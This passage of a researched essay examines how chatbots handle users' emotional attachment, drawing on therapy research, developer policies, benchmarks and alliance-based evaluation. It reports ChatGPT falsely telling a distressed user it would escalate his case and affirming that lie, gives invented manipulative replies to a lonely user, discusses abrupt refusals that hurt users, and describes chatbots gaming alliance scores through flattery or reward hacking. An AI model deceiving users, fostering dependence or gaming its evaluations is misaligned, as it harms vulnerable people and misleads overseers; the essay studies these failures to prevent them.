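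This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The team used a looser significance threshold for these comparisons (p < 0.10), and patients' own reports of their interpersonal problems did not show the pattern. Three years after treatment ended, the advantage had shrunk to 2.2 points and could have been due to chance. *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions* (Siegel, Binder and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of the same trial, reports a large benefit for women with poor relationship histories and slight harm for men with good ones, which makes it even harder to predict who should get an interpretation. *When Is Transference Work Useful in Dynamic Psychotherapy?*, an editorial on this line of research, describes an older worry, still unresolved, that too much attention to the transference can make patients "inordinately anxious", especially in brief therapy.

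If a chatbot told users that they were responding to it as they would to a particular relative, it would be using a technique that adds no benefit on average, on people nobody had assessed. In the Norwegian study, the assessment included a two-hour interview rated by at least three clinicians. The therapists had 10 to 25 years' experience and trained for up to four more years to deliver both versions of the treatment equally well. In the case of Colin, the bus driver, a chatbot has only the messages he types after work.

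However, the patients in the trial who benefited from interpretation had the most troubled relationships, so if developers could assess users well, never interpreting might withhold help from those who need it most. That would be worth testing in a therapy chatbot with clinicians involved, but it doesn't justify a general-purpose assistant telling Colin that it reminds him of his father.

A chatbot loses little by not interpreting a user's relationship with it. On average, patients whose therapists talked about colleagues and relatives improved as much as those whose therapists interpreted the patient-therapist relationship. Asking a user about his brother is probably a better default than asking about his relationship with the chatbot.

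### Seven steps for a chatbot

Therapists also state limits in advance. The Norwegian patients knew they would have 45 minutes a week for a year, and their therapists discussed the ending with them whichever treatment they received. Together with Freud's rule, this suggests how a model could respond to attachment:

1. **State the limits early.** Before a conversation becomes emotional, the user should know that this is an AI, what it will remember, and what happens if they seem to be in danger.
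2. **Notice the signs.** These include declarations of love, phrases such as "the only one", cancelled plans, and returning several times a night for reassurance. Any one of them is weak evidence, so the model should ask before it assumes anything.
3. **Answer the feeling.** The user has just said something that was probably embarrassing to say, and the next sentence should acknowledge it.
4. **Be truthful about what the model is.** It should not claim human love or a human past. Nobody knows for certain what, if anything, a model experiences, so it should not claim to know that either.
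5. **Claim no need or longing.** A user who thinks the chatbot suffers without them has a reason to stay that has nothing to do with their own good.
6. **Support other ties.** The model should show interest in the people the user mentions and help with those relationships, without ordering anyone to go out and make friends.
7. **Let the user leave.** A goodbye should get a goodbye.

The fourth step covers what a model can do as well as what it is. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it was going to "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. This was false, but when he asked whether it was telling the truth, ChatGPT said yes. Falsely assuring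 someone that a conversation will be reviewed can do more harm than falsely claiming affection, because a person in trouble may stop looking for help.

### Three ways to answer Colin

Suppose Colin has been using a general-purpose assistant for weeks to work out how to make peace with his brother. One night he types that the assistant is the only one who listens and that he thinks he loves it a bit, and he adds that this is probably mad. The table gives three invented replies to this message and to what he does next.

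| What Colin does | Exploiting reply | Cold reply | Sound reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says he thinks he loves it | "I love you too. Nobody understands you like I do." | "I am a language model and cannot have relationships." | "It isn't mad. People get fond of whatever helps them think, and it sounds as if you needed to be heard tonight." |
| Asks if it would miss him | "Every second. It's so empty here without you." | "No." | "No. I'm an AI, and I don't sit waiting between our chats. You never have to look after me." |
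| Mentions he has cancelled Sunday lunch with his brother | "Good. Spend Sunday with me." | "I can't advise on family matters." | "You've put weeks into patching things up with him. Do you want to leave it cancelled, or write to him tomorrow?" |
| Says he has an early shift | "Already? There's one thing I never told you." | "This conversation has ended." | "Sleep well, then." |

In the first row, the exploiting reply returns Colin's love and puts the chatbot above everyone else he knows. The cold reply corrects a mistake he hasn't made, since he knows he is typing to a chatbot, and he will probably take it as a rebuke. The sound reply deals with his embarrassment first. It doesn't agree that nobody else listens to him, because the chatbot has heard only his side.

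The cold and sound replies to his second question both honestly say no, but the sound one gives a reason he can check against how the software works, since an ordinary chatbot runs only when a message arrives. It leaves open what, if anything, happens inside the model while it is replying. Its last sentence relieves him of a duty that companion apps often create.

The third row matters most for Colin's life. The exploiting reply treats the cancelled lunch as a gain for the chatbot, while the cold one abandons the task he and the chatbot have worked on for weeks. The sound reply refers back to that task to remind him of his own goal. It still offers to leave the lunch cancelled, because he may have a good reason, and suggests writing tomorrow, when he'll be less tired.

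The last exploitative reply is a hook like the ones that kept people chatting to Jessie. The cold reply sounds automated. The good reply is three words long because anything more would keep him up.

None of the good replies mentions his father's newspaper, even if Colin has told the model about it. If he makes the connection himself, the model can ask him about it. If he had written that he couldn't go on, the model would need to ask directly about suicide and help him reach someone, whatever else they were discussing.

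Other products need different responses to attachment. A therapy chatbot can connect the conversation to an agreed programme and its end date. On a companion app, Colin may have asked for a character who says "I love you", which an adult can enjoy as fiction. The character could stay affectionate in the story but answer truthfully when he sincerely asks what it is, and never plead with him to stay when he leaves.

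### What developers prescribe

OpenAI's rules are closest to steps five and six. Since October 2025, its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has instructed them to respect users' real-world ties and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, for users of all ages, the model "should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". For users known or predicted to be under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for relationships with people. When a teenager seems to need more support, the model should point them toward parents, teachers, counsellors or others they trust.

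Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to judgement. It allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about their other sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That test would permit nightly talks that help Colin ring his brother, but would count against talks he'd be ashamed of in the morning, even if he asked for them.

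The reflective test defines the problem better, but OpenAI's rule is easier to check. A grader can read a reply and decide whether it encourages an exclusive relationship, but someone has to ask Colin, preferably during the day, to know what he would endorse on reflection.

Companion apps can't simply adopt either document, because they sell the relationship. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. That protects teenagers on the service but gives no guidance on how a character should treat an attached adult.

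### Scores on emotional reliance

OpenAI published its first test of emotional reliance in October 2025. The company collected difficult conversations and used a language model to judge whether each reply broke its policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of GPT-5 complied in 50.7 percent of cases, and the version released on 3 October complied in 97.6 percent. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update.

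The fall in failures from 49.3 to 2.4 percent is a huge improvement, even if the test exaggerates it. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score was bound to be low, and it doesn't mean that ChatGPT encouraged dependence in half of ordinary conversations. But the choice of cases can't by itself explain so large a fall. Training can evidently change this behaviour within weeks.

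In later, harder tests, a language model plays a user who reacts to each reply over a long conversation, and graders check every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for ChatGPT's August update, reports the scores below and results from a separate test for users under 18.

| Model | Replies that complied in long simulated conversations | Compliance in the under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | not given |
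| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

Newer models didn't always do better. The share of non-compliant replies rose from 1.1 percent with the June update to 3.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable on this test and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model on real users. A month later, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both kinds of test.

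Small differences in the failure rate per reply can add up over a conversation. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in 20 replies would be 1 − 0.989²⁰, or 20 percent, for the June update and 1 − 0.961²⁰, or 55 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures, and these simulated users are deliberately difficult. Still, a score of 96 percent per reply is less reassuring than it looks for people who talk to the model every night, because they receive so many replies.

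The tests also measure only half of Freud's rule. They detect when a model returns the user's love, but a cold reply such as "I am a language model and cannot have relationships" would presumably pass every time. OpenAI separately measures needless refusals, but a reply can comply with a request and still be cold. The scores don't show whether users become less dependent, because the simulated users have no lives outside the conversations.

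OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised less "friend"-like behaviour. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18, based on more than 4,000 prompts that outside testers tried before and after the launch. The product refused explicit sexual role-play in testing, but parents received no alerts when testers using more than a dozen linked accounts explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The rating covers far more than attachment, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's scores on emotional reliance. The missing alerts do show that a promised safeguard can fail in the product families use.

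### When a refusal hurts

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a model can harm users by backing away at the first sign of strong feeling, even if the aim is to avoid encouraging attachment. They call this Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm. For example, a user confides something painful and the chatbot responds warmly, but then a safety rule triggers a stock message saying that it can't continue. The user may feel rejected or ashamed just when they most need support, and may be less willing to seek help from anyone afterwards.

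Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users OpenAI had in July 2025, that would be about a million people a week.

Their alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard, turns a refusal into a series of steps. The chatbot explains its safety rules before any crisis. When a risk appears, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the feeling, and says plainly which limit applies. It then offers two to four safe options, such as doing a breathing exercise, drafting a message to a friend, or planning a call to a helpline. It takes responsibility for the limit ("These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you"), helps plan the next step, checks that the plan suits the user, and explains how to resume later.

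Much of this is ordinary rupture repair for a rupture that the chatbot's own rules caused. The suggested wording is sometimes worse than the idea. In one line, the chatbot proposes taking a step together "within what's safe for both of us", which implies that it is in danger too. In another, it tells the user what they can keep building when they come back. That may be kind after a crisis, but it also invites someone who is already attached to return to the chatbot instead of the friend they have just written to.

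Nobody has tested either the harm or the remedy properly. The evidence for the harm is mainly an anonymous social media post and remarks by users in earlier research who found such refusals "limiting" or "unsettling". Ni and Yang call the standard a design hypothesis and ask for randomised trials. Ni also founded a company that works on human-AI interaction. In the closest experiments, by Kirk and colleagues, some people reported distress after parting from the coldest model, but that model was cold throughout and didn't refuse anyone in a crisis.

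A trial would also have to check for a danger that Ni and Yang themselves raise. A gentler refusal takes longer, and the extra minutes could keep someone in a risky conversation when they should be talking to a person. Researchers could randomly vary the wording of refusals and measure how users felt an hour later, whether they had contacted anyone, and whether they had kept trying to get the dangerous information. If the gentle version left people feeling better but less likely to ring a helpline, it would be hard to recommend.

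### Can a model be warm without seeking a relationship?

The sound replies to Colin rest on the assumption that a model can be kind without inviting a relationship. The trials by Kirk and colleagues can't show whether this is possible, because their steering vector changed every component of relationship-seeking at once.

A model can write warmly without claiming to have feelings. "That sounds like a miserable shift" is warm and concerns only Colin, while "I was worried about you all day" makes a false claim about the model. A study could measure the effects of tone and of such claims separately by giving each person one of four models, with a warm or plain tone and with or without claims about the model's own feelings. If the warm tone produced most of the comfort and the claims produced most of the separation distress, developers could keep the tone and drop the claims.

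The separation may be less clean in practice, since Freud's patients fell in love with analysts who claimed no such feelings.

### Keeping limits over months

A model that answers Colin well on the first night may not answer him well on the ninetieth. By then its memory holds dozens of affectionate exchanges, and a model that tends to go along with its users may treat affection as the agreed tone. OpenAI's tests simulate extended conversations, but not months of separate chats with stored memories.

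The closest evidence comes from office work, where OpenAI tested whether agents running on GPT-6 Astra could keep track of what they were allowed to do across a chain of tasks. When the number of tasks in between doubled from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate violations rose from 8.6 to 19.7 percent, though no violations were severe. Emotional limits may not weaken in the same way, but we can't assume that they hold.

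Developers could easily check whether a model's memory of a user makes its answers needier. They could ask it "Would you miss me?" once with an empty memory and once with three months of fond conversations loaded, then compare the answers. If the second answer is needier, they could repeat the limits in the instructions that accompany every chat, so that the limits don't depend on what the model remembers.

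### No supervisor and no duty of care

A therapist who handles a patient's love badly can consult a supervisor and may lose their licence. In *Dear Dr Danielle*, an advice column from the American Psychoanalytic Association, the psychoanalyst Danielle Knafo objects that a chatbot has no stake in the consequences of its words and "will not appear in court". On this view, replying well to a user's attachment isn't enough, because nobody is accountable when the chatbot replies badly.

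The objection is most serious when a life is at risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died. A therapist who heard the same things would have had a professional duty to try to protect her.

One reply is that the company can bear the duty, since it can appear in court even if the model can't. Another is that software is easier to supervise than a therapist, because a second program can check every message, while therapy sessions usually have no witness. But checking helps only if someone acts on the result. When Adler analysed Brooks's transcripts, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny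 group of human reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

Knafo proposes making mental health professionals core members of the teams that design these systems, rather than consultants brought in after a crisis. They could supervise the model's general behavior by reading samples of conversations and changing its instructions, much as a supervisor reviews a trainee's sessions. They couldn't watch over each user, so a chatbot should never imply that a person is following the conversation unless one is.

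## Using alliance measures to evaluate models

Clinicians who supervise a model can read only a small sample of its conversations. An alliance score could help them evaluate the model, and could help developers choose between two versions. It takes minutes to collect and predicts how patients fare in human therapy. But a chatbot can score highly by pleasing its users without helping them, and the risk grows if its developer trains it on the score.

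### Four ways to get a score

| Who rates | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own experience of the chatbot | Scores for goal, task and bond | A few minutes each, plus recruitment | Unhappy users leave, and some items don't fit |
| Simulated users | A written persona and a conversation | The same scores, from a language model playing the user | Computing time | Simulated people are too alike |
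| A language model reading transcripts | A transcript and a scoring guide | Estimated scores, sometimes with reasons | Computing time, plus human ratings to check it against | It takes polite words at face value |
| Trained observers | A transcript or recording and a manual | Scores, or coded events such as ruptures | Many hours of training and reading | They disagree, and can't see what the user privately feels |

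Only users know what a conversation was like for them, but a questionnaire written for therapy may make little sense to them. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians played patients in 120 interviews with an AI that takes psychiatric histories, then received the WAI-SR. After 50 of the interviews (41.7 percent), they marked every item as not applicable because they felt that a single diagnostic interview doesn't involve agreeing on long-term goals. Fatigue can't explain this, because the WAI-SR came first and they completed the later questionnaires at high rates. Only 21 of the 60 planned comparisons between two versions of the AI had usable scores, which was too few to detect a difference.

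Simulated users always answer alliance questionnaires. *DMT-CBT* (2026) prompts a language model with a counselling transcript and asks how the client "would likely answer" the Working Alliance Inventory. *CARE-Bench* (2025) also uses the inventory to score counselling models that talk to simulated clients.

Simulated patients resemble each other too much. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 language models with real people who had the same total scores on symptom questionnaires. Real people reach the same total in different ways. For example, one may sleep badly while another feels worthless. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less and, on most questionnaires, reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. At fairly high depression scores, real people answered "not at all" 10 to 15 percent of the time, while the models did so at most 4.5 percent of the time. Even students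 told to fake an injury for money gave answers closer to those of genuine patients than any model did. In interviews, giving a model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation.

Those were symptom questionnaires, but the same fault would matter for alliance ratings. For example, Xu's students disagreed about whether they wanted a chatbot to lead or to follow. If every simulated user reacts like the average one, a developer won't learn if a model suits most people but harms a few.

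A language model can also rate a transcript from the outside, as an observer would. In *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a model scores 12 items from 1 to 7. Two of the goal items describe a poor alliance, so they count in reverse:

goal score = ((8 − item 4) + item 6 + (8 − item 10) + item 11) / 4

A session rated 2 on both reversed items and 5 on the other two would score (6 + 5 + 6 + 5) / 4 = 5.5.

Such scores need to be checked against human ratings, but human observers also disagree. Therapists in groups of five rated the ruptures and repairs simulated by Chai and colleagues. Their agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 depending on the question, where 0 means no better than random answers and 1 means identical answers. On a five-point scale, a typical rating was 0.6 to 0.7 points from the middle of its group's ratings.

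### How well software recovers human ratings

In 2020, Simon Goldberg and colleagues showed that software could learn to predict clients' alliance ratings from the words spoken in recorded sessions. The software produced one overall score with no explanation.

In *CARE*, which is unrelated to CARE-Bench, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by predicting the goal, task and bond scores separately and giving reasons for each. They used 793 text sessions between 82 clients and professional counsellors on a Chinese platform. For each of the 12 ratings a client gave after a session, GPT-4o drafted an explanation from the transcript and an expert corrected it. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the ratings and explanations, then tested it on clients who were not in the training data. The table shows how strongly each set of estimates correlated with the clients' own ratings.

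| Who estimated the client's rating | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o without special training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

CARE only read the conversations afterwards, yet it did better than the counsellors who had taken part in them. However, a correlation shows only whether CARE puts sessions in roughly the right order. Its average squared error on the goal scale was 1.00, slightly better than the 1.04 or so from guessing the overall average for every session, which is the square of the ratings' standard deviation. Its bond predictions beat that baseline by more, at 0.70 against 0.86. CARE can therefore help to pick out a counsellor's weaker sessions, but a developer shouldn't use it to decide whether a chatbot's average passes a fixed mark.

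CARE wrongly inferred a high level of respect when one client wrote politely but arrived late and left early. It might make the same mistake with a chatbot user who types "thanks, that's really helpful" and never comes back.

Combining interviewers' judgments with automatic text analysis may give better estimates of patients' experience than either alone. Shi, Balazia and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis*, studied 107 conversations between interviewers and patients with depression. Patients rated whether they felt better, found the talk helpful and could share personal things easily. The interviewers' estimates of these ratings correlated with the actual ratings at 0.365, and the best text model's estimates at 0.286. Averaging interviewer and model estimates gave correlations of up to 0.403.

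In that study, the interviewer's words predicted the patient's rating better than the patient's own words did (0.298 versus 0.192 with the same method). If this also holds for chatbots, automated scores will mostly depend on how the chatbot writes, which is the part of the conversation that training can most easily change.

### What an agreement of 0.81 means

Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, compared language models with trained students who rated transcripts of human therapy. They report an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. The version they use can be written as:

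ICC = S / (S + (R + E) / k)

S is how much the sessions really differ, R is how much the raters differ in general strictness, E is the remaining disagreement, and k is the number of raters whose scores are averaged. If a model always scores two points higher than a student, their plain correlation can still be perfect, but the ICC falls because the gap counts toward R. The ICC also rises with k, because averaging reduces the effect of individual raters' quirks.

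Agreement between the model and the students ranged from 0.60 for the therapist's expressed warmth and concern to 0.81 for rapport, which Chen and colleagues measured with four bond items. Agreement on some emotions was at first as low as 0.45, with GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues judged those scores inadequate and measured the emotions again with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the lowest score, for fear, to 0.71.

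The 0.81 for rapport is higher than the agreement among the students, which was 0.72. But six students rated rapport, and if their average has a reliability of 0.72, the reliability of a single student's ratings is only 0.72 / (6 − 5 × 0.72) = 0.30. The plain correlation between the model's ratings and the students' was 0.68, which is still good, though it shows agreement with psychology students and not with clinicians or clients.

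It is also unclear what the rapport score is useful for. Rapport in one session did not predict how much clients disclosed in the next (coefficient −0.003). Chen and colleagues suggest that observers may see a different relationship from the one the client feels.

Such a check takes a lot of human work. Twenty-seven students each spent 15 to 17 hours rating samples, more than 400 hours in all. The models could then score all 243,407 turns of conversation.

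### The gap in validation

All of these scorers were tested on conversations between people. None has been checked against the alliance ratings that people give a chatbot.

The closest studies of real users measured something other than the alliance. In *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025), an AI guided people through an exercise after they had watched distressing videos. An AI grader and human graders scored how well the AI delivered the exercise in 100 of these conversations, and their scores correlated at 0.52.

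*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI. Five people coded signs of emotional overreliance, such as leaving important judgements to the chatbot or having difficulty disengaging. Openly available language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2 percent of conversations, but in only 9.8 percent of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5 percent of conversations. A tool that flags these behaviours could help find people to follow up with, but it doesn't measure an alliance.

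To validate an alliance scorer for chatbots, researchers could ask users of several models to complete the WAI-SR and share their transcripts. At least one of the models should tend to flatter users, because if users rate flattery highly, a scorer might match their ratings perfectly and still mislead a developer.

### When the score becomes the target

Bond items measure how liked and respected a person feels, and praise can easily produce those feelings. No trial has isolated how much flattery raises a bond score. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, warmer and probably more sycophantic models made people feel more understood without improving their emotional health.

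Suppose a developer trains a chatbot until CARE's predicted bond score rises by one standard deviation. Since the prediction correlates with clients' ratings at 0.46, we would expect users' ratings to rise by 0.46 standard deviations. Early alliance correlates with outcome at about 0.22, so users' symptoms might improve by 0.46 × 0.22, or about 0.10 standard deviations. Even this small gain assumes that both relationships are causal and still hold after training. The chatbot could instead learn phrases that raise CARE's score without raising users' ratings, or learn to flatter users, which would raise their ratings without improving their symptoms.

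Using a different alliance questionnaire wouldn't solve the problem. Bouchard (2018), in *Assessment of the Therapeutic Alliance Scales*, pooled studies of 15 versions of these questionnaires in human therapy and found that none predicted outcome better than the others.

One group has already trained a model on something it calls working alliance. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, wanted a chatbot that could do motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Their simulated patients smoked or were obese. Training worked as follows:

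1. At each turn, the chatbot writes several possible replies.
2. In one version of the method, a simulation continues the conversation for five more steps after each reply.
3. GPT-3.5 reads the results and fills in two questionnaires, one on satisfaction and one on working alliance. The average of the two is the reply's score.
4. The best and worst replies form a training pair if their scores are far enough apart.
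5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to write the better reply, and the whole cycle runs seven times.

The alliance questionnaire has 17 items, none of them about agreed goals or tasks. They include "The therapist shared its feelings with me" and "The therapist made me feel close to it." A chatbot can satisfy the first only by claiming to have feelings, which is relationship-seeking behaviour. Half of the training signal therefore rewarded much of the same behaviour that Kirk and colleagues' steering vector added.

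The alliance score rose from 3.39 to 3.78 with the five-step version, and satisfaction rose from 3.52 to 4.19. Conversations also shortened from 43.7 turns to 34.4, so the chatbot had not learned to prolong them. But the final scores came from the same GPT-3.5 evaluator that had supplied the training signal, and no human users took part. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, and report that human assessments agreed moderately with the evaluator. We can't tell whether their chatbot became a better counsellor or only learned what GPT-3.5 rewards. Human raters could find out by reading transcripts from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and scoring them for flattery and agreement on goals.

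### What the benchmarks score

A benchmark gives every model the same test, so developers can compare models before anyone uses them. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one for companionship, *INTIMA*, from 53 detailed accounts on Reddit. It has 368 prompts covering 31 kinds of behaviour, such as thanking the chatbot for being the only one who understands. A language model then labels parts of each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neither.

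On the project's *AI-Companionship Leaderboard*, Gemma-3 averaged 95.2 for companionship-reinforcing replies, GPT-5-mini 80.5 and Phi-4 59.5. Scores also varied widely with what users said. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet scored almost the same when users described the assistant's traits (79.7 and 78.3), but very differently when users revealed a vulnerability (35.7 and 91.7). All of these models are now old.

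INTIMA is quick and easy to repeat, but its labels are coarse. Follow-up questions can be labelled as a way of retaining users, so asking Colin whether he wants to leave Sunday lunch cancelled could count against a model. A cold reply would presumably score well, as in OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaced INTIMA's single judge with three language models, and all three chose different labels in only about 1.57 percent of judgements. This makes the labels more stable, though the models could still make the same mistake.

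*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in whole counselling conversations with simulated patients. A language model scored each conversation from 1 to 6 on clinical competence, ethics, response to the patient, therapeutic alliance and faults typical of AI, such as wordiness. All 12 models averaged below 4, and they did worse in longer conversations and with more severely ill patients. Newer models may do better.

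To check the judge, four psychologists rated 60 conversations. Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the psychologists' average was 0.38, which means they put about 69 percent of pairs of conversations in the same order, ignoring ties. When two models had talked to the same patient, the judge agreed with the psychologists about which had done better 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Pairs of psychologists agreed with each other about as well or worse, with taus between 0.12 and 0.39. These figures are for the average of all five scores, so they don't validate the alliance score by itself.

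Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warmth from useful support in *CompanionBench*. Their simulated users, which learned to write from real conversations, hold back personal information at three depths. Fixed rules determine when a reply leads them to reveal more. In one example, a woman who is getting married next year says she is terrified of marriage. Her deepest fear is losing control of her life, and she dreads hearing that she is overthinking it. If the chatbot recognizes that she is afraid of giving up her say in her own life, she tells it more. The reply "Oh sweetheart, that's such a normal thing to feel" sounds warmer but makes her withdraw.

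Among 28 systems tested, models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure was offering warmth in place of support. This is a useful warning that a model could earn a high bond score by being warm without being supportive. But the test counts deeper disclosure as a success, even though a companion app could lead a lonely man to confide only in it.

Simulated clients can also mislead the people who build them. In *PatientAct* (2026), a language model judging four ways of simulating therapy clients ranked them differently from human evaluators.

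### What they miss over weeks of use

CompanionBench conversations last 20 turns. In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, the clinician epachesky gives the same length for MindEval and VERA-MH, a test of safety in mental health conversations, and 10 turns for SIM-VAIL, which simulates vulnerable users. epachesky also notes that in SIM-VAIL, some steps that reduced openly harmful replies encouraged emotional dependence. In VERA-MH, one clinician sometimes saw "high potential for harm" in a reply that another considered best practice.

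In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that short tests miss the harm that matters most, because damaging spirals often last hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Each reply may look acceptable while the user sleeps less and sees fewer people. Longer transcripts wouldn't be enough, since people can write the same words in very different states of mind. Morrin wants researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and then to track their sleep and behaviour.

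Even real chat logs can cover only a short period. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had records spanning about two and a half hours or less. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer test that scores both harmful and supportive behaviour over several turns, but only a study of people can show what happens to them.

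### A battery of measures

A developer needs several measures that are hard to satisfy with the same trick. This battery combines quick tests of the model with a randomised trial of its users.

| Measure | How to collect it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and task scores | WAI-SR after two weeks, counting "not applicable" answers | A training change |
| Bond score | The same questionnaire, reported separately | Only a warning |
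| Planted ruptures | Testers withdraw or object at set points, and observers code the response | A release |
| Goodbyes | Testers say goodbye at various points in a chat | A release |
| Separation distress | Weekly ratings during the trial and one after it | Only a warning |
| Time with other people | Days in the past week spent with friends or family outside work | A training change |
| Wellbeing | Questionnaires before the trial and three months after it | A release to everyone |

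Developers can use tests with planted ruptures and goodbyes to decide whether to block a release, because testers can run them within days and a failure clearly comes from the model. The rupture tests should include longer conversations, not only single replies to written scenarios like those from the 3RS manual. Some testers should agree flatly and then say less and less, as Liz did with her therapist. Others should call a useful exercise silly, and a model that drops it at once should fail. Simulated users can run most of the tests, but people should run some because simulated users tend to make distress easy to see.

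Developers can use low task or goal scores to decide what to work on. Low scores are a poor reason to block an assistant if many users answered "not applicable", because those users may only have wanted a letter drafted. A high bond score with low task scores is a reason to check transcripts for flattery.

Separation distress alone is weak evidence of harm, since people also miss things that were good for them. Spending less time with other people is more worrying, though a user may have good reason to avoid someone, such as a violent relative. If users' average time with other people falls relative to a control group, the developer should change how the model talks about users' friends and families.

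*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the therapy chatbot Ash, includes some short questions that could be adapted. Participants rate their satisfaction with their personal relationships from 1 to 9 and report how many of the past seven days they left home. The second question would work badly for Colin, who drives a bus all week and may see no friends. The study's only alliance item is about working toward agreed goals, which suits a short survey better than a bond item would.

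Some people's answers will call for a conversation with a clinician. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) provide questions for this in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, covering how and why a patient uses AI, their attachment to it, and its effects on their beliefs, safety and daily life. They stress that the framework is an interview guide, not a scale, so it shouldn't be used to add a score to the table.

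Many models are replaced before a trial with a three-month follow-up could finish. Developers could therefore run the quick tests on every update and the full trial on an occasional model, then check whether the quick tests predicted how that model's users fared. If they didn't, passing the quick tests should no longer be enough for a release.

### Two invented models

The models and numbers in this example are invented. A company offers two assistants, A and B, and wants to keep one. It randomly assigns 3,000 new volunteers to A, B or no chatbot for eight weeks, with 1,000 in each group. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone answers every questionnaire.

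| Invented result | Model A | Model B | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | – |
| Goal, 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | – |
| Task, 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | – |
| Whole WAI-SR, 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 3.67 | – |
| Planted ruptures handled well | 38% | 71% | – |
| Plain replies to goodbyes | 81% | 98.5% | – |
| Separation distress, 0 to 100 | 44 | 35 | – |
| Days a week with friends or family | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
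| Change in wellbeing at three months (100-point scale) | −0.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

A scores much higher on the bond. It also scores slightly higher on the whole questionnaire, because its lead on the bond outweighs its lower goal and task scores. A company that looked only at these two rows would keep A.

B does better on the other rows. If changes in wellbeing have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or 0.89. B's users did 3.0 points better than A's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 4.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A's users did 1.5 points worse than people with no chatbot, but the interval for that difference runs from −3.3 to 0.3. Because it includes zero, the trial doesn't show that using A is worse than using no chatbot.

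Colin would probably rate his bond with A a 5 because A agrees with him about his brother. B might ask what he had wanted to say when his brother cut him off. Colin might be annoyed by the question and give B a 3 on Tuesday, but ring his brother on Saturday.

In a real trial, the company should also try to reach people who stopped using their chatbot, since dropouts could distort the alliance scores.

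The company should keep B and withdraw A. A's replies to goodbyes and its handling of ruptures would have been enough to stop its release, though its higher separation distress alone would not have been. If the company wants to repair A, it should remove the bond score and similar ratings from the training signal and reward A for staying with a task when a user objects without good reason. The company will then need new planted ruptures for the retest, because A may have learned the old ones.
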